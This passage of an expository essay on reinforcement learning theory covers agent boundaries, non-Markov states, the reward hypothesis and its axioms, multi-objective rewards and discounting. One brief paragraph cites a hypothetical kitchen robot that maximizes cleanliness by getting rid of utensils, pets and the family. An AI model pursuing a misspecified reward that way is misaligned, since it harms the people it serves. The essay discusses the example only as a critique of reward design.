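Martin and colleagues connect their work to *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the body. Clark and Chalmers imagine two people going to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries and trusts. They argue that the notebook should count as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. On their view, Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

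The main objection, from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that such arguments rest on confusing a cause with a part. Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but it doesn't follow that the notebook thinks or is part of what thinks. Defenders reply that they don't rely on the causal link alone, because the notebook also plays the same role as a memory. Critics answer that the role is not the same, since human memory has features that a notebook lacks, such as interference between old memories and new ones.

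The grid experiments can't settle this dispute, because we should expect a learner that can see a path to do well with fewer weights whether the path is part of its memory or merely a useful tool. Martin and colleagues also argue that their paths meet criteria other researchers have used to count slime mould trails as external memory. One criterion is that a memory can change, which the fixed paths cannot, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the criteria may need refining.

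Reinforcement learning can treat Otto's notebook as part of the agent or as part of the environment. If it is part of the agent, writing in it belongs to the update rule and Otto has a huge number of internal states. If it is part of the environment, writing is an action, reading is an observation, and he has far fewer internal states. His behaviour and expected return are the same in both descriptions. Putting the notebook in the environment makes it easier to predict what he will do if he loses it, but a model of his ordinary week might be simpler with the notebook inside the agent.

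### Signs of a bad state

A bad choice of state can produce values that never settle. This can happen to the squirrel that doesn't remember whether it visited the bush yesterday. If it visits one morning in ten, a visit earns 9 on average, which is better than bark. If it responds by visiting nine mornings in ten, a visit earns only 1 on average, so it goes back to bark, and the value of a visit rises again. A squirrel that always gathers plenty of experience before changing its habits will repeat this cycle for ever.

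Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes the general problem with treating observations as states. An agent that does this can estimate the transition probabilities and work out the best policy for them, but following the new policy changes the probabilities. The survey also notes that Q-learning may not converge in this situation.

The values can still settle if the agent doesn't act on them while it learns. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that Q-learning converges if the agent follows one fixed randomized policy throughout. A squirrel that keeps visiting the bush one morning in ten will settle on an average reward of 9 for a visit. But if it then acts on that average and goes every morning, it will find no berries after the first day. Sinha and colleagues prove that the values an agent reaches in such cases depend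 on how it behaved while learning. In an MDP, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent behaves, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. One check is therefore to learn the values twice, with different amounts of exploration, and see whether they agree.

Another sign that a state is incomplete is that events it leaves out still help to predict what happens next. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) turns this into a statistical test and tries it on a game in which a hidden tiger's growl is heard from the correct side 70% of the time. If the last growl came from the left, the next will come from the left with probability 0.58. If the last two both came from the left, the probability is 0.64, so the latest growl alone is not a complete state. The test can detect this kind of dependence from data. Adding the tiger's true position to the state restores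 the Markov property.

The same check works on an agent's behaviour. The alternating squirrel's choice yesterday perfectly predicts its choice today, but someone who models it without memory will see only that it visits the bush on half of all mornings, and may conclude that it chooses at random. Either the squirrel has an internal state that the model leaves out, or it can see something near the nest, such as a twig, that the modeller has missed. Removing the twig would show which explanation is right.

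## Stating a goal as a reward

The squirrel's rewards are easy to write down because they depend only on food. Rewards for "get home safely" or "be a good neighbour" are harder to write down. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he proposed in 2004, is that we can think of all goals and purposes, including these, as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes a different claim, that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception and language, serve to maximize reward. In one of its examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects, and may have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion to collect more. This claim could be true even if some goals could not be stated as rewards, and it could be false even if all goals could, for example if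 language arose in some other way.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues separate the two claims and examine only Sutton's. They work out exactly which goals can be stated as a reward.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories. A policy can lead to different histories by chance, so the preferences must also rank lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. One policy is better than another if the lottery it produces is always preferred from some time onwards.

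A reward expresses the goal if it ranks every pair of policies as the goal does. The reward must be Markov, which here means that it depends only on the latest transition (an observation and the action that follows it). The discount factor γ may differ between transitions. For example, a discount of 0 ends an episode, and a constant discount gives the ordinary discounted return.

The theorem is that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility.

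- **Completeness.** The preferences give a verdict on every pair. Someone may prefer tea to coffee, prefer coffee to tea or like them equally, but she may not find them impossible to compare.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, she prefers tea to juice.
- **Independence.** If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a raffle ticket for an apple to one for a banana, provided that both tickets have the same chance of winning and the same consolation prize.
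- **Continuity.** Suppose she prefers a pastry to a scone and a scone to a broken leg. Then some gamble between the pastry and the broken leg is exactly as good to her as the scone, though the chance of a broken leg may be one in a billion. This may sound absurd, but people do cross a busy road to get to a better bakery.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns adding the same event to the start of two different histories. Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film and has to take a bus first. The axiom requires the bus ride to multiply the strength of that preference, and of every other preference she has, by the ride's discount.

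If the ride's discount is 1, she doesn't care which of the two it delays. A coin toss between "ride, then concert" and "film" is as good to her as a coin toss between "ride, then film" and "concert". Both give her an even chance of the concert, of the film and of having to take the bus. For other discounts the coin has to be biased. If t·A means the transition t followed by history A, the axiom says that these two lotteries are equally good:

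- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

### From preferences to a reward

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying their four axioms have a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, so we can give the empty history, ε, a utility of 0.

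We could reward each transition by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a transition could then depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

Temporal γ-indifference removes the dependence on the past. Let r(t) be the utility of a history that contains only t. Put h in place of A and ε in place of B, and set the expected utilities of the two lotteries equal:

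[u(t·h) + γ(t) u(ε)] / (1 + γ(t)) = [u(t) + γ(t) u(h)] / (1 + γ(t))

Multiply both sides by 1 + γ(t). Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this leaves

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the recursive form of the return, with a discount that can vary. Conversely, for any reward and discount, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, and rearranging this gives the axiom.

The discount is therefore part of the goal, and the next section covers its effect on choices over time. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the goal, but adding a constant to every reward can. With a discount factor of 0.8, the squirrel's return is 1 for eating the nut now and about 0.12 for burying it. If we add 1 to the reward for every step until the nut is gone, eating returns 2 and burying returns about 5.1, because the squirrel now earns a reward for each step it waits.

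### Coffee before a nap

Suppose a woman likes a pastry and a nap equally. Coffee beforehand improves the pastry but ruins the nap. Her utilities might be:

| What follows | Without coffee first | With coffee first |
|---|---|---|
| Pastry | 4 | 6 |
| Nap | 4 | 1 |

If coffee has reward r and discount γ, then r + 4γ must equal 6 because of the pastry and 1 because of the nap. It can't equal both, so no Markov reward can express her goal.

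Coffee changes the utility of a history h by r − (1 − γ)u(h), according to the formula above. This change can depend only on how good the rest of the history is, not on what happens in it. A reward could therefore imitate a woman who wants coffee before a pastry but not before a nap, if she likes naps much more than pastries. For example, if a pastry is worth 2, a nap is worth 6, and coffee has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.5, then coffee raises the pastry's value to 3 and lowers the nap's to 5. But this model attributes her refusal to delay, so it predicts that she will also refuse coffee before a film she likes as much as a nap. Offering her coffee before the film would test the model.

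Recording the coffee in the observation fixes the problem. A pastry with coffee and a pastry without it are then different transitions, with rewards of 6 and 4. A nap earns 1 with coffee and 4 without. Coffee earns 0 and has a discount of 1. An empty cup on the table would be enough of a record, like the squirrel's twig.

Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states, so ten such facts can multiply it by 1,024, and a learner needs experience of each state. Someone also has to know which facts matter. In the extreme case, the observation includes the whole past. Any preferences that satisfy the other four axioms can then be expressed as a reward, but the agent never meets the same state twice. So a violation of temporal γ-indifference often means only that the goal needs a larger state, but enlarging the state this way does not fix a violation of any of the other four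 axioms.

### Left at one junction and right at the other

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, knows only the reward she sets. The paper's simplest example of a task that Alice cannot convey has two states and two actions, and Bob has to choose a different action in each state. Bob might be a courier who passes two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other, but may choose which is which. Of his four policies, only left-right and right-left are acceptable.

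Suppose some reward made both acceptable policies optimal at both junctions. An optimal policy uses only actions that achieve the maximum in the Bellman equation for v*. At the first junction, left-right turns left and right-left turns right, so both actions achieve the maximum there. By the same argument, both achieve it at the second junction. Any combination of these actions is therefore optimal, including left-left and right-right.

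The problem remains whatever the discount factor and the connections between the junctions. It also remains if one acceptable policy is allowed to be better than the other, as long as both must be better than the unacceptable ones. If right-left is not optimal, then changing its action at one of the junctions gives a policy that is at least as good, and that policy is either left-left or right-right.

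Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates temporal γ-indifference. As with the coffee, the value of turning right at the second junction depends on the first turn, so recording that turn in the state solves the problem.

Alice could also pick left-right, then reward its two actions with 1 and the others with 0. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that a reward can make any single deterministic policy the best one. But they prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies. Learners in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones they might reach.

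Abel and colleagues tested how often a task cannot be expressed as a reward by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results do not show how often a designer would meet the problem, because random sets of policies are not a sample of the tasks people care about.

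The more practical result is an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or shows that none exists. It calculates how often each relevant policy takes each action in each state, then uses linear programming. However, a task can have a reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be in.

### What the agent could have done

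Alice may want Bob to be someone who would return a lost wallet, even if he never finds one. In that case, a policy of returning wallets and a policy of keeping them produce the same history, so every reward gives them the same return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that goals concern outcomes. This is a serious restriction for anyone who thinks an honest person differs morally from someone who would steal but never has the chance.

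Skalse and Abate describe a related class of goals, which they call modal tasks. One example is to always be able to return to the starting point. A robot vacuum cleaner can meet this goal without ever going back, because the goal concerns where it could go. If Alice has the floor plan, she can penalize every spot from which the robot couldn't return. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each particular environment. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

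They regard this as a serious limitation, because finding the dead ends was part of what the robot was supposed to learn. It is less serious for someone who has only one house to clean. A modal goal can still be useful there if the robot trains in a simulation. The simulation may have a few errors, so avoiding places near the top of the stairs is safer than only avoiding falls.

### Risk

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate independence. Many people would take a million dollars for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. In each pair, we can describe the two options as having the same result 89% of the time, which is a million dollars in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence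 requires people to ignore that shared part, which leaves the same choice in both pairs.

No utility for money fits both choices, so no reward based on money does either. One reply is that ending up with nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. If the history includes that regret, the choices no longer violate independence. But if we can add a new feeling to explain every violation, the axiom doesn't rule out any choices.

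Bowling and colleagues instead reply that people can behave irrationally in pursuit of goals that satisfy the axioms. This helps a designer deciding what to ask of a machine, but not someone who wants an as-if description of the choices people make in Allais's example.

Ordinary caution is consistent with independence. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Someone whose utility is the square root of her total would choose this way, since the guaranteed 5 has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of √11/2 ≈ 1.66.

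This kind of caution can instead conflict with temporal γ-indifference, because the value of the next 5 depends on how much she already has. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns can differ only in their zero point and unit. (The proof assumes both use the same discount factor, of at least 0.5.) So we can't replace a reward with another whose return is the square root of the original's. But if the state records the running total, we can reward each increase in its square root. Without discounting, the first 5 then earns 2.24 and the next 5 only 0.93.

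A penalty for variance is harder to deal with. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. A policy's score is its average total reward minus λ times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1, which is better when λ is above 2. The agent must remember the first reward to follow this policy. Bowling and colleagues therefore trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference and solve it by adding the first reward to the state.

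The larger state makes it possible to reward the right policy here, but not to express the preference for low variance in general. With λ above 2, the same agent would refuse a free coin toss that paid 1 for heads and 0 for tails, because the toss scores 0.5 − 0.25λ and refusing scores 0. Yet it would accept a guaranteed payment of 1. This violates independence, so no Markov reward can express the full ranking, however much of the past the state records.

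### Several goals at once

Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. For a simpler case, suppose that a taxi has three ways of driving and that only speed and comfort matter:

| Way of driving | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Smooth | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the compromise gets 4 whatever the weights are. At least one of fast and smooth driving gets 5 or more, so no weighting picks the compromise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use the general form of this problem in *Scalar reward is not enough* to argue that agents need several rewards at once. Skalse and Abate prove that if preferences depend only on the expected returns of several rewards, a single Markov reward can express them only if a weighted sum of those rewards does. Apart from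 special cases, this rules out judging a policy by its worst score or by how many targets it meets.

Someone who favours a single reward could answer that the designer can reward the taxi at the end of each trip with the lower of the two scores instead of their sum. This reward is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the others. It is still a single number, but during the trip the state has to include both scores so far.

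Skalse and Abate's theorem still holds, because it concerns averages over many trips. A taxi that drives fast on half its trips and smoothly on the rest averages 5 for both speed and comfort, so its worst average is higher than the compromise's. But every trip scores 0 for either speed or comfort. The designer has to decide whether she cares about the averages or about each trip.

Strict priorities are a different problem because they violate continuity. If safety always comes first, no amount of time saved can make up for even the smallest increase in the risk of an accident. A taxi that followed this rule would never leave the garage if staying there was the safest option. Most people who say "safety first" probably just mean that safety should have a very large weight, which a reward can express.

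Limits on an average are harder to dismiss. Engineers use the term constrained MDP for a problem in which the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose that a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping average emissions within a limit:

| Shift | Earnings | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | At the limit |
| B | 5 | 1 above the limit |
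| C | 0 | 1 below the limit |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether C replaces the chosen shift. The company then prefers B, because choosing B averages 2.5 and stays within the limit, while choosing A averages only 0.5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs violate independence.

They add that such goals also violate a weaker condition, that the best way to continue should not depend on alternative pasts that never happened. If the coin comes up in favour of B, the taxi exceeds the limit and relies on a C shift that did not take place. This is a strong objection for a single taxi. But a company with a thousand taxis has hundreds of actual C shifts to set against the B shifts, so it has a good reason to care about the average. The histories should then describe the whole fleet.

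### Values that resist comparison

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that we can't compare two things without saying in what respect. A stick may be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues use her work to question completeness. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and even a walk on the beach and a breakfast are hard to compare. At a talk on the paper, summarized by Hadi, Alison Gopnik raised Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, whose obligations to his family and drive to paint could not be measured on one scale.

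Being unable to compare two things is different from liking them equally. Suppose someone cannot decide between careers in law and music. If she liked them equally, a slightly higher salary in law would make her choose law. If she still can't decide after the salary goes up, she didn't like them equally, and she doesn't prefer either one, so her preferences are incomplete.

A reward can't represent two options as incomparable. If Alice assigns numbers to two careers that she can't compare, Bob will pursue whichever has the higher number, even if the difference is only 0.001. His choice doesn't reflect her considered opinion. She could give Bob a rule for asking her in such cases, but she would have to base it on something other than her comparison of the two careers.

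### Is a single reward enough?

Silver and his co-authors wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals as well as risk-averse utilities. The results above support the claim about weighted combinations, but they support the claim about risk only if the utility satisfies independence and the state records whatever the utility depends on, such as the total reward so far. Silver and his co-authors also prefer a single reward because they consider maximizing it the general problem, whose solution covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself a special case of a list of rewards.

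An agent with a list of rewards needs a way to settle conflicts between them in order to act. If its way of doing so satisfies the five axioms, a single reward would produce the same ranking. Separate rewards still have a practical advantage when priorities change. An agent that has received separate rewards for food and water can learn about both and adjust quickly when water becomes more important, whereas an agent that has received only their sum can't tell how much of it came from water.

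At the talk that Hadi summarizes, Michael DeWeese defended a single reward by arguing that the brain has a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as a walk on the beach and an apple. On his view, apparent violations of the axioms may come from shortcuts the brain takes because its resources are limited.

Vamplew and colleagues had already objected to this kind of argument. They accept that a region at the front of the brain may represent something like a common currency, but the relative values of rewards change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. A single reward is still possible, because hunger and thirst can be part of the state. The change would be a problem only if relative values differed between situations with the same recorded state.

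The common currency doesn't prove Sutton's hypothesis either. It may explain how an animal chooses between an apple and a walk, but the animal's choices needn't satisfy independence or any of the other axioms. A later section covers the separate question of what in an animal corresponds to the reward.

In one example, Silver and his co-authors expect a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness to need perception, language and even the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the whole family. This is a good objection to using cleanliness as the only reward, but it doesn't show that maximizing reward fails to produce intelligence, because the robot would need a great deal of intelligence to outwit a whole family.

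Glukhov's argument about entrepreneurs is a better test of whether reward explains what people do. He estimates that the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, because the rest of society gets most of the benefit. A defender of the model can add a sense of calling to the innovator's reward, but Glukhov asks why so few people would have one. The modeller would also have to fix the size of this added reward beforehand, as with the squirrel's rewards.

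## Weighing rewards that come later

Two squirrels can agree that a nut is worth 1 now and 10 in winter but still make different choices, because one of them cares less about later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, a nut that stays in the ground for twenty steps is worth 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.22 now, so burying it is better. With γ = 0.85, it is worth 0.39, so eating it now is better. The better choice changes at γ ≈ 0.891, where 10γ²⁰ = 1.

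Such a small change determines the squirrel's choice because the squirrel applies the factor twenty times. Going from 0.9 to 0.85 lowers the factor by less than 6%, but repeating that reduction twenty times leaves about a third of the value. Small changes also matter when rewards never stop. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant income worth over 10% more.

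The length of a step matters just as much. If a step is a week, a discount factor of 0.9 per step is about 0.985 per day. A modeller who mistook 0.9 for the daily factor would value the buried nut at about 0.000004.

### Deadlines

One way to avoid discounting is to count all rewards up to a deadline equally and ignore the rest. The sum is then finite, but the value of a state depends on how much time is left, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. For example, a football team that is a goal behind should take more risks in the last minute than in the first, so the state has to include the time left.

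The deadline also has to stay fixed. Suppose a fruit gets sweeter every day, and a monkey counts only the rewards of the next seven days. On Monday it plans to pick the fruit on Sunday. On Tuesday its seven days run until the following Monday, so it plans to pick the fruit then. It postpones again each day and never eats the fruit. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this time inconsistency, meaning that the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. A fixed lifetime avoids the problem.

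### Survival, impatience or convenience

A discount factor can represent the chance of surviving each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) takes this interpretation from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou. If a squirrel has a 10% chance of dying at each of the 20 steps before winter, it has a 12% chance of reaching winter, so burying a nut worth 10 has an expected reward of 1.22. The squirrel discounts the nut because it may die first, not because it is impatient. If the transition probabilities already include its death, discounting for survival would count the same danger twice.

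The discount factor can also stand for impatience, in which case it is part of the agent's goal. Learning more about predators would change a discount based on the chance of survival, but not one based on impatience.

Often the modeller discounts only to keep the sum of rewards finite. Discounting also makes values easier to calculate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it turns the Bellman equation into a contraction: if we put guessed values into the right-hand side, the largest error in the results is at most γ times the largest error in the guesses. Repeating the calculation therefore leads to the right values from any starting guesses.

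But a discount factor chosen for convenience can change which policy is best. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and gives an example with six squares in a row and a goal at one end. The five moves from the far end to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the far end costs 1 per step. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and staying put for ever has infinite cost. With a factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying put costs 10, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

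*ProCredit* (2026) reports that discounting similarly led language models to use fewer turns when they were learning to carry out tasks over several turns. Their success rate barely changed on easy tasks but dropped on medium and hard ones, which need more turns. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortest attempt at a task received the highest average credit in over 90% of groups of attempts.

A lower discount factor can still help an agent learn. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), neural-network learners generally perform more stably with a factor below 1, even when the objective has no discount. The best factor depends on the task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares factors by their effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. The best horizons were 16 and 32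 steps for collecting rewards scattered around a grid, and 128 steps for a grid with four rooms and one large prize. Choosing a factor to help the agent learn doesn't change the objective, so we should judge the resulting policy by its undiscounted reward.

### Average reward

An agent that never stops can instead maximize its average reward per step. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) recommends this for all such agents. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 straight away and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both options return the agent to the choice after five steps, they average 0.2 and 0.4 per step, so it should wait. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.84 takes the 1 every time and gets half as much reward.

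The average reward per step also measures how much an agent loses by waiting. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that R-learning, which Schwartz proposed in 1993, works like Q-learning but measures each reward relative to this average. In our table, a squirrel that has buried a nut can only wait, so burying takes twenty steps longer than eating. If the squirrel normally earns ρ per step, burying is better when 10 − 20ρ is greater than 1, which means ρ is below 0.45. A squirrel surrounded by food should therefore eat the nut, and one that seldom finds any should bury it.

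However, anything that happens only once has no effect on the long-run average. If the squirrel gets a single nut and nothing after that, the average is 0 whether it eats the nut or buries it.

Naik and colleagues' main argument is about agents that can't represent every policy. In an MDP, at least one policy has the highest discounted value in every state. If the agent can't represent such a policy, it may have to choose between one policy that is better in some states and another that is better in others. To say which is better overall, we have to give each state a weight.

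For an agent that never stops, a natural weight is the fraction of time it spends in each state. But with these weights the expected reward at every future step is the policy's average reward, r̄, so the discounted value is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor no longer affects which policy comes out best. It still affects Q-learning, which compares discounted values separately in each state.

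We could give all the weight to the agent's starting states. Naik and colleagues object that a long-lived agent may never return to them. This objection is good for a data centre's cooling system but weaker for squirrels, which are short-lived and all start life in a nest.

A discount factor close enough to 1 also leads to the policy with the best average reward. But how close it has to be depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and many learning algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches 1.

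### A discount that depends on the situation

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) lets the discount differ between transitions, as Bowling and colleagues do. In one test, a taxi must take a passenger to her destination, and each turn adds a small penalty. With a discount of 0 at the pick-up, the taxi ignores the rest of the trip. It makes as few turns as possible on the way to the passenger but then has to make more afterwards, and its total reward is −8. With a discount of 0.1, it takes some account of the rest of the trip, and its total reward is −7.7.

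Setting the discount to 0 at the wrong event is worse. If it is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pick-up point with the passenger on board, the taxi keeps driving back there. Each visit stops the penalties for the rest of the journey from counting, so the taxi never delivers the passenger.

Pitis goes further and allows a factor above 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. In his example, a walker follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but not climb back up. Pitis values staying on these paths at 50, 0 and 100 respectively, and also assigns values to plans that include jumps. No fixed factor fits all these values. With a factor of 0.9, rewards that fit the best plans make staying high worth −30 and staying in the middle worth −20, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that a fixed factor can always reproduce the best policy and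 its value, but as the example shows, it may misrank the policies of an agent that makes mistakes.

Earlier theorists had ruled out discount factors above 1 because values would grow without limit if the agent repeated the same action forever. Pitis replies that some actions can't be repeated. In chess, for example, White can't move a pawn to e4 on every turn, so a player doesn't need an opinion about a game in which that happens.

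### When preferences reverse

Hyperbolic discounting values a reward A after a delay D at A/(1 + kD), where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have either 10 on a certain day or 15 two days later:

| When she compares them | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the 10 is due | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Three days before | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| On the day | 10 | 5 |

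She plans to wait for the 15 but changes her mind in the last three days. With exponential discounting, the value of the 15 divided by the value of the 10 is

15γ^(D+2) / 10γ^D = 1.5γ²

The delay D cancels out, so at any distance she prefers the 15 if γ is above about 0.816 and the 10 if it is below. Fedus and colleagues credit Robert Strotz (1955) with showing that exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting based on delay alone that never produces a reversal.

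Hyperbolic discounting also fails to keep the return finite in a task that never ends. With k = 1, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

The evidence that Fedus and colleagues cite for hyperbolic discounting in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons dates mostly from 1975 to 2004. They acknowledge that other researchers have disputed the hyperbola's accuracy. People also discount large and small sums at different rates, so someone who reverses her choice over a million dollars might not do so over one dollar. A 2002 review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, which Pitis cites, concluded that the standard discounted-utility model of human choice "has little empirical support". These findings are clearer evidence against a single fixed discount factor than for any particular curve.

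Testing whether someone discounts exponentially or hyperbolically requires more than one delay. If she is indifferent between 10 now and 15 in two days, her indifference fits both an exponential model with a daily discount factor of 0.816 and a hyperbolic model with k = 0.25. But the exponential model predicts that 15 in twenty days is worth 0.26 to her now, compared with 2.5 under the hyperbolic model.

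### Can a reversal be rational?

Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers either $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, because the stranger might not come back. But if he offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, because a promise that is still good after a year will probably be good a day later.

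Sozou's argument makes this precise. Suppose the agent survives each day with probability γ but doesn't know γ, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its chance of surviving D days is then the average of γ^D:

∫₀¹ γ^D dγ = 1 / (1 + D)

This is the hyperbola with k = 1, and other beliefs about the danger give other curves.

The argument can justify different answers to the stranger's two offers, but it doesn't justify the change of mind in our table. An agent that has survived for ten days has learned that its world is probably fairly safe. Its chance of surviving two more days is now 11/13, so waiting for the 15 is worth 12.7, still more than the 10. It would have a reason to take the 10 if what it had learned no longer applied, for example if a different stranger were making the offer. Fedus and colleagues also cite Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin (2005), who show that uncertainty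 about when rewards will arrive can produce reversals.

A reversal could also come from the way an agent calculates values. Fedus and colleagues built a program that learns several values, each with its own exponential discount factor, and combines them to approximate hyperbolic discounting. This uses the same integral as Sozou's argument. We therefore can't tell from a hyperbolic curve alone whether an animal is uncertain about its survival or averages over many discount factors.

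### Is a project just a chain of choices?

Reversals raise the question of how anybody finishes a long project. According to *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada thinks a project is a series of decisions about what to do next. Someone who spends half a day assembling furniture repeatedly chooses the most valuable next action, and she keeps going because the values stay much the same. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that people plausibly have a reinforcement learning architecture from which deliberation and planning arise.

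Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that it is rational for people's intentions to resist reconsideration, because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another. Intentions also follow different rules from desires. As *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out, someone can reasonably want two things she knows are incompatible, but she can't reasonably intend both.

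*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* tests the two views on a task that takes effort and is due by Friday. Each day of delay increases the risk of missing the deadline, yet people can plan to do such a task early and then do it. Suppose the effort of writing a report counts as a loss of 10 on any day, and waiting from Monday to Tuesday adds an expected loss of 2 on Friday.

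With an exponential discount factor of 0.9 per day, writing the report on Monday costs 10, while waiting until Tuesday costs 9 for the writing plus 1.3 for the delay, or 10.3. The writer therefore starts on Monday and doesn't need a prior intention to make her do so. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, waiting costs only 5 + 0.4 = 5.4, so she puts the report off. Ten days earlier, though, she would have preferred Monday, which then cost 0.91 compared with 0.97 for Tuesday. If people discount hyperbolically, they need something other than these momentary values to keep them to their plans.

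The paper considers three replies in defence of reinforcement learning and rejects them all. One is that writing early shows the report wasn't really a burden, but this makes the theory fit whatever the writer does. Another is that she takes the growing risk into account, which does work for a writer who discounts exponentially. The last is that she simulates the early action and learns to treat a sequence of steps as one unit.

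Sripada could also add the plan to the state and attach a penalty to breaking it. A penalty of 5 would be enough to make the hyperbolic writer start on Monday. The intention would then influence her, but only by changing the values she compares.

Bratman's view still makes a different prediction about which options she compares. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical. By default, her intention filters out incompatible plans before she thinks about them, but she may reopen the question if a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington that day. Cariani proposes that she should do so when an alternative looks good enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to check. We could therefore test the prediction by offering her a much better alternative whose advantage shows only on careful inspection.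 She should miss it if her intention works as a filter, and find it if she evaluates every option fully. Cariani grants that an agent who can think without effort doesn't need a filter.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) objects that planning means simulating the outcomes of actions, so people choose ends and means together instead of forming an intention first and then working out how to carry it out. Its evidence is experiments in which people's first choice reflects its likely consequences. These experiments show that people can look ahead a few stages, but not that they keep recalculating their career plans in the same way.

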